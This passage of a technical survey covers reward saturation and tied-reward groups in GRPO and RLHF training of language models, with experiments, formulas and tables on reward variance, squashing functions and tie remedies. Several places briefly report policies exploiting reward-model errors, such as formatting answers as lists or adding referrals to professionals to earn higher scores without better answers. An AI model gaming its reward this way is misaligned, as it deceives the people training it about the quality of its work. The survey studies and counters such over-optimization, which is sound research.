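Razin and colleagues also proved a limit on how quickly the reward can rise. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient grows slowly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount therefore grows at least in proportion to the average initial variance to the power −1/3. They also constructed a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow for a simplified policy with one logit per answer. The true reward rises quickly with a second reward model, which ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but scores one good answer far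 above the rest.

Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with leave-one-out baselines and no division by the standard deviation. Human judgements are expensive, so they used the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on 80% of UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with ranked answers, and kept the rest for reinforcement learning. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had answers written by the policy itself. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores pushed closer together, with the ranking unchanged. They put all the reward models on a common scale before compressing the sixth model's scores. The table shows three of the five trained models.

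| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Training on the original ArmoRM scores optimized the true reward directly, but even this raised it less in the first two epochs (passes through the prompts) than training on one of the trained substitutes did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These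 correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the negative one partly reflects the decision to include a perfectly accurate model with low variance.

The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. In longer runs with the substitute reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited scoring errors. A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a larger rise in the true reward.

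Multiplying all rewards by a constant $k$ multiplies their variance by $k^2$, but it also scales the noise in the gradient estimate along with the signal. In preliminary tests, it did not change the pattern. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead trains a cost function, which acts as a negative reward, to have more variance, because this raises the upper bound on the gradient. A higher upper bound does not guarantee a larger gradient, and more variance is useful only if it reflects real differences between answers.

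### Saturation because the answers are all good

Reward saturation, in which the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy produces, can be the correct result. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that variance in reward helps when it reflects differences in quality and hurts when it separates equally good answers. One of the paper's prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The public reward model Skywork gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not. Most of the spread between these scores would therefore train the policy to prefer one correct answer over another.

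To remedy this, they sort scores into groups and treat all scores within a group as equal. They set the width of the groups by running the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its scores vary. On tests of instruction following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the raw ones, and often much better. Because the method deliberately discards variance, these results are evidence against maximizing variance for its own sake. The results are compatible with the Pythia experiment, where variance and accuracy together predicted the gain better than either alone.

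Saturation of this kind spreads as the policy improves. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) periodically checked which prompts had stopped giving a useful signal and found 443 newly saturated prompts by step 80. Over the same period, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems rose from 22% to 33%. The method adds constructed wrong answers to the solved prompts, so that training can again compare right answers with wrong ones.

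According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), training logs can show whether a run has used up its learning signal or failed. If it has used up its signal, rewards within groups still vary while the average is near its ceiling. If it has failed, the rewards within each group become identical early in training. This test works best when the maximum reward is known. A reward model's scale often has no fixed maximum, so a high, flat average may mean either that the answers are good or that their faults no longer lower the score. Finding out which requires having a different judge evaluate the answers.

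### Saturation because the reward model cannot tell the answers apart

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured reward saturation directly in machine translation by asking two large language models to grade translations from seven test sets, first one at a time and then side by side. The table gives the share of translations that received the highest possible score, from the test set with the lowest share to the one with the highest.

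| Judge | Graded singly | Graded side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

Giving fewer top scores is an improvement only if the translations differ in quality, as they did here. Gemini detected the difference far more often when it compared translations directly. On a set full of idioms and slang, it ranked a human expert's translation above a machine's in 51% of cases when it graded them separately, and in 89% when it saw both.

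Yang and colleagues then trained a translation model with GRPO, using smaller judges of both kinds. Rewards from the judge that graded translations one at a time rose quickly and flattened near the maximum early in training, while rewards from the side-by-side judge rose more slowly and kept varying. The researchers suspect that the policy had learned to produce whatever earned top scores, so the early plateau may reflect exploitation of the judge as well as its poor discrimination. When the judge gives several translations the same top score, they form a tied group, which the next section covers.

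A reward model's scores can also differ for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared a reward model's preferences with those of human annotators, using answers that two policies based on LLaMA 2 7B gave to 1,000 instructions. The reward model had done well on a standard preference test, but it disagreed with the annotators in about 40% of cases, and choosing at random would have produced 50%. Removing the instructions that caused disagreement improved the trained policy.

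Lu and colleagues use "saturation" differently, to mean that beyond a certain point, better reward models and better starting policies no longer produced better results from RLHF. Their experiment shows that enlarging small gaps between scores is risky, though it does not show that the scores were flat. Two pairs in five were misjudged, so many of the enlarged updates would point in the wrong direction.

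### Saturation because a squashing function flattens high scores

Developers sometimes flatten the reward on purpose. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The scores have no upper limit, so a policy can always increase its reward by raising them.

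Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose people would prefer one answer to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice the difference, and a learned reward model probably cannot measure it reliably. Yet with a KL penalty of weight 1, training to the optimum on the raw scores multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues replace the score $r$ with

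$$\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of an answer that is good enough. The factor then drops from 10 to 1.01. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the plain sigmoid, $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The table shows how much the transformed reward changes for a small change in the raw score.

| Raw score minus reference | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
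|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| +4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid both make the reward nearly constant for answers that score far above the reference. The sigmoid also does this for answers far below it, so the gradient would again vanish on prompts where the policy does very badly. This should be uncommon at the start of training, because Fu and colleagues take their reference answers from the model that the policy starts from. The log-sigmoid keeps almost its full slope for poor answers, so training focuses on improving them.

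Flattening is meant to guard against over-optimization, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model while the real quality of its answers falls. Very high scores are often the least trustworthy, and a vanishing gradient there gives the policy little push to raise them further. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, policies trained on raw scores turned more answers into lists and more often told users to consult a doctor or another professional. Both habits earned high scores without improving the answers, and the log-sigmoid reduced them.

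The reward flattens while the answers are still poor if the reference is too low, and the transformation has almost no effect if it is too high. Wang and colleagues got good results for helpfulness by setting each prompt's reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on that prompt. Using one fixed reference for all prompts gave worse results than using raw scores.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one epoch, had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model, and corrected the results for length. The policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons, the one trained with the log-sigmoid won 47.6%, and the one trained with the sigmoid won 70.8%. Over-optimization had ruined the raw-score policy by the end of the epoch, when the comparison was made, but a developer could have stopped training earlier. The KL penalty was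 very weak, and in a separate test a stronger penalty also improved the win rate. The researchers report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best policy reached during a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which made the choice of when to stop less critical. Qwen3-4B-Base, another model they tested, did not collapse when trained on raw scores.

The sigmoid also made less difference under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic, since bounded rewards make a critic easier to train. Another reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which undoes the flattening when all the group's scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

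## Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

When a checker marks answers only right or wrong, groups whose answers are all right or all wrong provide no training signal in GRPO. These make up between a quarter and four fifths of groups in published training runs.

### The arithmetic of a tie

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the advantages are

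$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

If one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean (1 or 0), so every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the checker's feedback is valid in both cases. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the feedback that all the answers share, so the advantages don't show whether the whole group succeeded or failed.

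The training signal disappears abruptly when every answer in a group gets the same reward. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group add up to $G\sigma^2/(\sigma+\epsilon)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator. For a group of eight, this sum is almost exactly 8 whether one answer is right or four are, and 0 if none is. Without the division by the standard deviation, the sum falls more gradually, from 2 with four right answers to 0.875 with one. Mishra and colleagues call GRPO a natural curriculum because it learns only from questions at the edge of what the model can do. With the division, every group that mixes right and wrong answers counts about equally, so the curriculum comes from how often such groups occur.

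If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Ties at G = 8 | Ties at G = 16 | Ties at G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Larger groups make ties less likely but take more compute. For a question that the model solves 1% of the time, reducing the chance of a tie to 5% takes about 300 rollouts.

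The benefit of larger groups is also smaller than the table suggests. At a success rate of 5%, 64 rollouts contain 3.2 successes on average, whether they form one group of 64 or eight groups of eight. With a plain reward-minus-mean advantage, the expected step per rollout is 63/64 of the true gradient for the group of 64 and 7/8 for groups of eight. The larger group size reduces the share of tied groups from 66% to 4% but increases the expected step by only 12.5%.

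### Why ties become more common during training

The chance of a tie is lowest when the success rate is 50% and rises as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. If a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time and answers each one eight times, fewer than one of the 100 groups will be tied on average. If training then moves 50 of the questions to 95% and the other 50 to 5%, the average success rate is still 50%, but about 66 groups will be tied.

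GRPO tends to sort questions into those the model nearly always solves and those it almost never solves, although it usually raises the average success rate too. Whenever a question's group contains both right and wrong answers, the update pushes the model towards success on that question, until nearly all its answers are right. A question that the model almost never solves rarely produces such a group, so its success rate stays low unless progress on other questions carries over.

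In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, one in single exchanges and the other in longer conversations. For most of training, if all of a prompt's rollouts were correct in one epoch, the chance that they would all be correct in the next was over 80% for the first model and over 90% for the second. Only about 20% of prompts produced any difference in reward between rollouts, even though the researchers had already removed overly easy and overly hard prompts from the single-exchange data.

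Yu, Li and colleagues (*EP-GRPO*, 2026) measured how often all eight answers in a group got the same reward during a GRPO run on the MATH dataset. The share of tied groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% at the end, and was 58.8% over the whole run. These groups contained more than 46 million tokens. The researchers conclude that the model "does not naturally outgrow this failure mode".

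A similar rise appears in agents that operate mobile phone apps through the screen. In Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero grew from 14% at the start of reinforcement learning to 48% later. A tap can earn partial credit for landing near the target, so eight taps usually get eight different scores. Pressing the back button or ending the task is either correct or not, so these actions produce ties far more often. The policy also became more deterministic during training, so its rollouts repeated the same action.

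Ties do not increase in every run. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with groups of 16 and saw the all-wrong share fall from nearly 45% to about 35%. This is compatible with sorting, because questions that stop being all wrong can later become all right, so the all-wrong share can fall while the total share of ties rises. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, found a roughly steady tie rate of 40% over 60 rounds of training in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Their separate sample of 100 groups contained 25 all-failed groups, 14 all-successful ones and 61 mixed ones. The tied share also varied with model size. In experiments by He and colleagues, it ranged from 45% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 28% for one with 14 billion, trained on the same 500 problems of medium difficulty.

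All these counts depend on the reward having few possible values. A length or format term can break a tie between equally correct answers.

### How ties dilute the batch gradient

A tied group also usually shrinks the gradient from the other groups in its batch, because most programs average the loss over all the batch's rollouts. Rollouts with an advantage of zero add nothing to the sum but still count in the divisor. If a share $z$ of the rollouts is tied, the gradient from the rest is $1-z$ times what it would be if the program averaged over the untied rollouts alone.

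Zhai and Wang tested this prediction in ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B. In ordinary GRPO batches, about 40% of rollouts were in tied groups. Removing some of these groups reduced the share to about 28%, so the gradient should have grown by a factor of 0.72/0.60 = 1.20. It grew by a factor of 1.16, averaged over four pairs of runs.

The paper infers that the model took parameter steps about 16% larger and suggests that this improved its results. However, the runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which rescales each step and so almost cancels a constant dilution factor. Under plain gradient descent, every step would be 40% shorter if 40% of groups were tied. Under Adam, the main effect is a noisier update, because only about 48 of the 80 rollouts in each ALFWorld batch contribute to it. The step size also fluctuates when the share of tied groups varies from batch to batch.

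### Do all-wrong groups cause poor performance?

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions on which every rollout failed and performance. They compared a naive version of GRPO with a stronger one at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they recorded this share and divided each version's test score by the higher of the two.

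This correlation does not show that all-wrong groups hold a model back. A weaker model fails more often and so produces more all-wrong groups, whatever effect those groups have on its training. The share of all-wrong questions is itself close to a test score. The comparison also covers only two versions of GRPO, which may differ in other ways that affect both quantities. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate runs.

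He et al. avoid part of the problem by measuring ties first and performance later. Across 245 training configurations, the share of tied groups during the first 100 steps correlated at −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH problems. But the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, each of which can influence both ties and accuracy. A causal test would have to keep the model and questions fixed and change only what happens to tied groups. Experiments with remedies come closest, although most also change something else.

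### Discarding tied groups and sampling more

DAPO, a 2025 training recipe for reasoning models, includes a step called dynamic sampling, which discards tied groups and keeps generating new ones until the batch is full of mixed groups. If a share $z$ of groups is tied, filling the batch takes $1/(1-z)$ times as many rollouts. That is 1.7 times as many when 40% of groups are tied, and five times as many at the 80% found in tool calling.

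He and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO, with discarding tied groups without replacing them, and with their own method, AVSPO, described below. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps with each method and averaged the results over three runs. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Generated answers used in updates | Rollout cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
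| GRPO | 65.3% | 65.0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Discard only | 66.2% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 1.0 |
| Discard and resample (DAPO) | 65.8% | 68.3% | 54.4% | 1.8 |
| Virtual samples (AVSPO) | 69.7% | 74.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

Resampling scored 3.3 points higher than GRPO on MATH but used 1.8 times as many rollouts. Liu and colleagues also report that dynamic sampling made training take significantly longer. When Zhang and colleagues gave DAPO and GRPO the same rollout budget, DAPO saved time on updates, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average test score was practically the same, at 34.1% with DAPO and 34.0% with GRPO.

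Dynamic sampling adds no assumption about which answers are better, because every update still depends on differences in the checker's rewards. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so the remaining questions keep the same weights relative to each other. The new information comes from additional rollouts, mostly on other questions. The hardest questions stay unsolved unless a later group happens to contain a success.

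Avoiding ties takes less compute than generating them. Liu and colleagues skip a prompt if all its rollouts were correct in the previous one or two epochs. They also generate several rollouts but update only on those with the most contrasting rewards. With both changes, training reached comparable performance 1.7 times as fast in single exchanges and 2.6 times as fast in longer conversations. Skipping recovers no information from ties and assumes that the model will keep solving prompts it has already solved. Their measurements support this assumption for most prompts, but the program cannot detect whether the model has forgotten how to solve a prompt while that prompt is being skipped.

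### Stopping rollouts early

An agent's rollout can involve dozens of actions, so a likely tie can be detected before the rollouts finish. Zhai and Wang pause each group of eight rollouts after ten of a possible 30 actions. For every pair of action sequences, they calculate the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other) and divide it by the length of the longer sequence. If the average of these values is below 0.12, they stop the group and leave it out of the update.

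In the sample of 100 groups, this rule would have stopped 21. Of these, 17 were true ties, made up of seven of the 14 all-successful groups and ten of the 25 all-failed ones. The attempts in the other 15 all-failed groups were too varied to distinguish those groups from mixed ones. The four groups stopped by mistake all began with the same drawer-by-drawer search and only later reached different outcomes.

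In four pairs of full training runs, early stopping reduced training time by 10.7%. Average success on 50 unseen tasks was 44.0% with early stopping and 41.5% without it. This difference is slightly more than one task and was not statistically significant. In one of the four pairs, the run without early stopping had the higher success rate.

The method therefore saves computing time without recovering any information from ties. It also assumes that rollouts which begin alike will end with the same reward. When they don't, the program discards a real difference. In the sample of 100 groups, these mistakes removed 3.3% of the total size of the advantages.

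### Giving hard questions more rollouts

A fixed group size gives easy and hard questions the same number of rollouts. Zhang and colleagues propose AERO, which allows an average of 16 rollouts per question but starts with eight for each. If all eight fail, the question receives two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared total runs out. Easy questions do not need their second eight, so a hard question can receive more than 16.

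With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions for which every answer was wrong was 26.1% under AERO, compared with 33.6% under GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. AERO used about 48% less total computation, and a training step took 19.1 minutes instead of 34.3. Both methods used the same amount of computation to generate rollouts, so the saving came from updates. AERO updates on an average of 4.6 rollouts per question because it discards many wrong answers when most attempts fail and keeps only four answers from groups in which every answer still gets the same reward.

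Average test accuracy in mathematics was 34.5% under AERO and 34.0% under GRPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On programming tasks, a larger model scored 26.4% under AERO and 23.8% under GRPO, which was a statistically significant difference. The evidence that AERO makes training more efficient is much stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model.

The additional rollouts recover real information, because the checker confirms every success they find. But the program then prunes the group to the first success and one failure, with advantages of +1 and −1, so the update no longer reflects whether the success took nine attempts or 19.

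### Adding rewards that no answer earned

Other methods change the baseline instead of the answers. AVSPO (adaptive virtual sample policy optimization), by He and colleagues, adds virtual samples, which are made-up rewards with no answers attached, to the calculation of a tied group's mean and standard deviation. It does this when the share of tied groups in a batch exceeds a threshold that adjusts during training. The virtual rewards lie between 0 and 1 if all the real answers are right, and between 0 and 0.1, excluding 0, if all are wrong.

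Suppose 40% of a batch is tied, which exceeds the threshold. The paper's formula then adds six virtual rewards to each tied group of eight. In an all-right group, these lower the mean to 0.79, and every real answer gets an advantage of +0.73. In an all-wrong group, they raise the mean to 0.025, and every real answer gets an advantage of −0.73. The advantages are equal in size because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the choice of 0.1 as the upper limit makes practically no difference.

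Zhang and colleagues do something similar for ties that remain after the additional rollouts. They replace the observed success rate $c/n$ with $(c+1)/(n+2)$, the estimate given by a uniform prior over success rates. Eight failures then give an estimated rate of 10% instead of 0%, so each failure's reward is slightly below the baseline. Hu and colleagues, who trained the phone agents, add one reward of 0 and one reward of 1 to every group. If eight rollouts tie, each then gets an advantage of +0.33 if they all succeeded or −0.33 if they all failed, before a further rescaling.

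These methods seem to invent a difference, but all the answers in a tied group still get the same advantage. What the methods restore is the absolute mark, right or wrong, which GRPO had subtracted. The baseline identity shows what this does on average. If an answer's advantage depends only on the rewards in its group, the expected update from that answer is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\big(\bar A_{\text{right}}-\bar A_{\text{wrong}}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, p,$$

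where $\bar A_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average advantages of right and wrong answers over all possible groups. This holds because the score gradients of right answers, weighted by their probabilities, sum to $\nabla_\theta p$, and those of wrong answers sum to $-\nabla_\theta p$. Pushing all-wrong groups down and all-right groups up widens the gap between the two averages. For any one question, the expected update keeps its direction, towards a higher success rate, and becomes larger.

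The assumption is about how much larger the expected step should be. For a question with a success rate of 5%, six virtual samples increase the expected step by about a fifth. They also roughly double the average squared advantage, a rough measure of noise, because training now pushes down every answer in two thirds of the groups. If the model can never solve the question, $\nabla_\theta p$ is zero, so the added pushes are only noise and act like the constant negative reward discussed earlier. In groups where every answer is correct, the pushes reinforce whichever answers the model already prefers.

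AVSPO improved average scores by 4 to 6 points over GRPO across six Qwen2.5 models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with GRPO scored 58.6% on MATH problems. Adding virtual samples only to groups where every answer was right raised the score to 60.8%, adding them only to groups where every answer was wrong raised it to 63.2%, and adding them to both raised it to 67.2%.

Two details weaken this evidence. The GRPO runs were poor. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 86.3% on GSM8K before training, 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% after AVSPO, so AVSPO may have partly repaired a damaging training set-up. The paper also reports that AVSPO cut the share of tied groups from 28–45% to 11–18%. When virtual samples were added only to all-correct groups, the share of such groups fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, although reinforcing correct answers should make them more common. This suggests that the count includes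 the virtual rewards, in which case the reduction in ties largely follows from the method's definition.

The comparison with phone agents is smaller but cleaner. Hu and colleagues tested the agents on ordinary screens and on altered ones, where the right response was usually to stop or go back. Adding the two fixed rewards raised success on altered screens from 78.3% to 79.3% but lowered it on ordinary screens from 64.4% to 63.8%. Adding both the fixed rewards and a rescaling that depends on the spread of each group's rewards raised success to 80.2% on altered screens and 65.6% on ordinary ones.

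### Ranking tied answers by entropy

Some methods go further and distinguish between tied answers, or between the tokens within them. The checker gives no basis for these distinctions, so they must come from the model itself.

RL-ZVP, a 2025 method described by Yu and colleagues, computes advantages for tied groups from the policy's entropy at each token. Tokens where the policy was uncertain therefore get different advantages from tokens where it was almost certain. The method requires no additional rollouts, but it assumes that the uncertain tokens are the ones that matter.

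Yu and colleagues provide some support for that assumption. They took 2,460 problems that a trained model had solved and replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution at random. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones. Uncertain tokens are thus more often decisive, but the experiment doesn't measure whether the model chose well at them. They also had another language model judge individual steps, and it rated 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions as correct. Penalizing the decisive tokens of a failed answer more heavily will therefore often penalize good decisions.

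EP-GRPO compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference model. In a tied group, tokens that have become more likely since the start of training get a positive signal in right answers and a negative one in wrong answers. The method then subtracts the average signal of tokens at a similar stage of reasoning, so it pushes down the probability of some tokens even when all eight answers are right. The method also assumes that changes since the start of training show which tokens deserve credit.

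EP-GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 18.1% to 22.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 27.1% to 30.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also changes the advantages in groups with mixed rewards, so these gains do not isolate the effect of using groups with identical rewards.

### Penalizing confident mistakes

Feng and colleagues use the model's confidence to distinguish between answers in all-wrong groups. Their method, LENS, gives each wrong answer the reward

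$$\tilde r_i=-\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\bar\pi_i}{D-\bar\pi_i},\qquad D=2\max_j\bar\pi_j,$$

where $\bar\pi_i$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens. The more confident the model was in a wrong answer, the lower the reward. The program subtracts the group's mean, does not divide by the standard deviation, and multiplies the result by 0.25.

If a group has 16 wrong answers, eight with a mean token probability of 0.9 and eight with 0.8, their rewards are −0.0625 and −0.05. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives advantages of about −0.006 and +0.006, so LENS makes the eight less confident wrong answers more likely. These advantages are small compared with those in mixed groups, which are typically around 1, and the multiplication by 0.25 makes them smaller still.

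The derivation of the formula assumes that a question has several equally good correct answers and that an ideal policy divides its probability evenly among them. The policy's probability for an answer, divided by a factor $D$ that reflects the question's difficulty, is then an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Fitting these estimates to the checker's marks by maximum likelihood produces an ordinary policy gradient plus a penalty that grows with confidence in wrong answers. LENS estimates $D$ from correct answers. An all-wrong group has none, so LENS sets $D$ to twice the highest confidence in the group.

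LENS raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B, averaged over two runs. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 72.7% to 75.3% for Llama and from 82.7% to 84.4% for Qwen, which is consistent with the idea that the penalties preserve alternative answers. LENS also adjusts rewards in mixed groups, but the paper reports strong gains from the all-wrong groups alone.

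The method generates no new answers and gets no further information from the checker. It treats confidence as a weaker, auxiliary signal and therefore reduces its weight. It assumes that when all answers are wrong, the less likely ones are more promising to explore. This is reasonable if the model keeps repeating a confident mistake, but harmful if the most confident answer contains nearly correct reasoning with one slip and the least confident one is nonsense.

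## What still moves the model when the main reward is tied

If every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the part of the loss that depends on the advantages contributes nothing to the update. Parts of the training program that don't use the advantages can still change the model. Many rewards also include a small secondary term, such as a length penalty, so two equally wrong answers can earn slightly different rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns that slight difference into a full-sized advantage.

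### Forces that do not pass through the reward

*PowerAtlas* (2026) proves that a tie removes the reward gradient but can leave the KL penalty active. A policy with two answers shows where the remaining terms lead. Let $p$ be the probability of the first answer, $z$ its log-odds, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ its log-odds under the reference model. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ and an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$, the expected change during a tie is

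$$\Delta z \propto p(1-p)\,\big[\lambda\,(z_{\text{ref}}-z)-\eta z\big].$$

The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, and the entropy bonus pulls it towards equal probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the answer 408 a probability of 80% and training has raised this to 95%. If the question's rewards then stay tied, with $\lambda=0.04$ and $\eta=0.01$, the probability falls and settles at about 75%. Both pulls weaken as the policy approaches certainty, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks. The KL pull is zero while the policy equals the reference model, so if every group is tied from the start, the KL penalty alone won't move the policy.

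*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the KL pull on 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantage signal vanished, and the paper infers from its measurements of advantages, KL divergence and accuracy that the KL term dominated the updates.

Tied groups add nothing to a batch's reward gradient, but they still contribute to its KL and entropy terms. If half the groups are tied, the relative weight of those terms doubles. *RAGEN-2* (2026) defines a ratio that captures this shift, the size of the reward-independent gradient divided by the summed sizes of the reward gradient and the reward-independent gradient. The ratio equals 1 for a tied group whenever either term is active. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the shift in weight as a reason to discard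 tied groups, because it could make training less stable.

The optimizer also moves the model, through momentum and weight decay. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used typical settings of AdamW with a momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.000005 and a weight decay of 0.01. Momentum makes each step follow a running average of past gradients. If steady gradients give way to batches in which every group is tied, the next steps are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on times the earlier size, which adds up to about nine more full-size steps in the old direction. Weight decay shrinks the trained weights by at most 0.006% over the run's 1,200 steps. Those weights were a small addition to a frozen model, so decay pulled the policy very slightly back towards the original. These figures follow from the update rule, and Lee and colleagues did not measure either effect.

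Updates from other prompts can matter far more, because all prompts share the same weights. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes a training run with Metis-1.6 Logos, a 10-billion-parameter language model. Three quarters of the training prompts were formatting and tool-use tasks that a short checklist can solve, and the rest were mathematics. None were science questions, so science contributed as little reward gradient as a permanently tied prompt would. Yet after 198 steps, the model's answers to graduate-level science questions were shorter by a factor of 5.2, and its accuracy on them had fallen from 52.0% to 43.4%.

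Vollmer concludes that brevity learned on the easy tasks had spread to science. Accuracy on competition mathematics also fell, from 60% to 40%, even though the training included mathematics, and the run tightly limited answer length. The lack of science prompts in training therefore cannot explain the whole decline. But the change on untrained questions was measured directly, and it is much larger than momentum or weight decay could produce.

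### How a ten-token difference becomes a full-sized advantage

Suppose a model answers a question twice and gets it wrong both times, once in 800 tokens and once in 810. The checker gives both answers 0, and the designer subtracts 0.0001 per token to discourage rambling. The rewards are −0.0800 and −0.0810. Their mean is −0.0805, and each lies 0.0005 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.0005. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the shorter answer an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1.

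Now let the penalty be a hundred times smaller. The distances from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of 100, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. For a penalty of $\beta$ per token and a length difference of $\Delta\ell$,

$$A_{\text{short}}=\frac{\beta\,\Delta\ell/2}{\beta\,\Delta\ell/2}=1,\qquad A_{\text{long}}=-1.$$

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. Only the small constant in the denominator limits how much the division enlarges a tiny difference. If the constant is 0.000001, the advantages in the example are still about 0.998 in size, and they fall below 0.05 only when the penalty is as small as 0.00000001 per token.

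The same thing happens in larger groups. In the earlier example, scores of 0.71 and 0.70 produced the same advantages as 1 and 0. But the length penalty has almost no effect in a group that mixes right and wrong answers. With four right and four wrong answers, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and ten extra tokens lower an answer's advantage by 0.002. In the all-wrong pair, the same ten tokens lower it by 2.

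Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for two wrong answers whose reward $g(\ell)$ falls smoothly with length. The advantages are

$$A_1=\frac{r_1-r_2}{2\sigma_r},\qquad A_2=-A_1.$$

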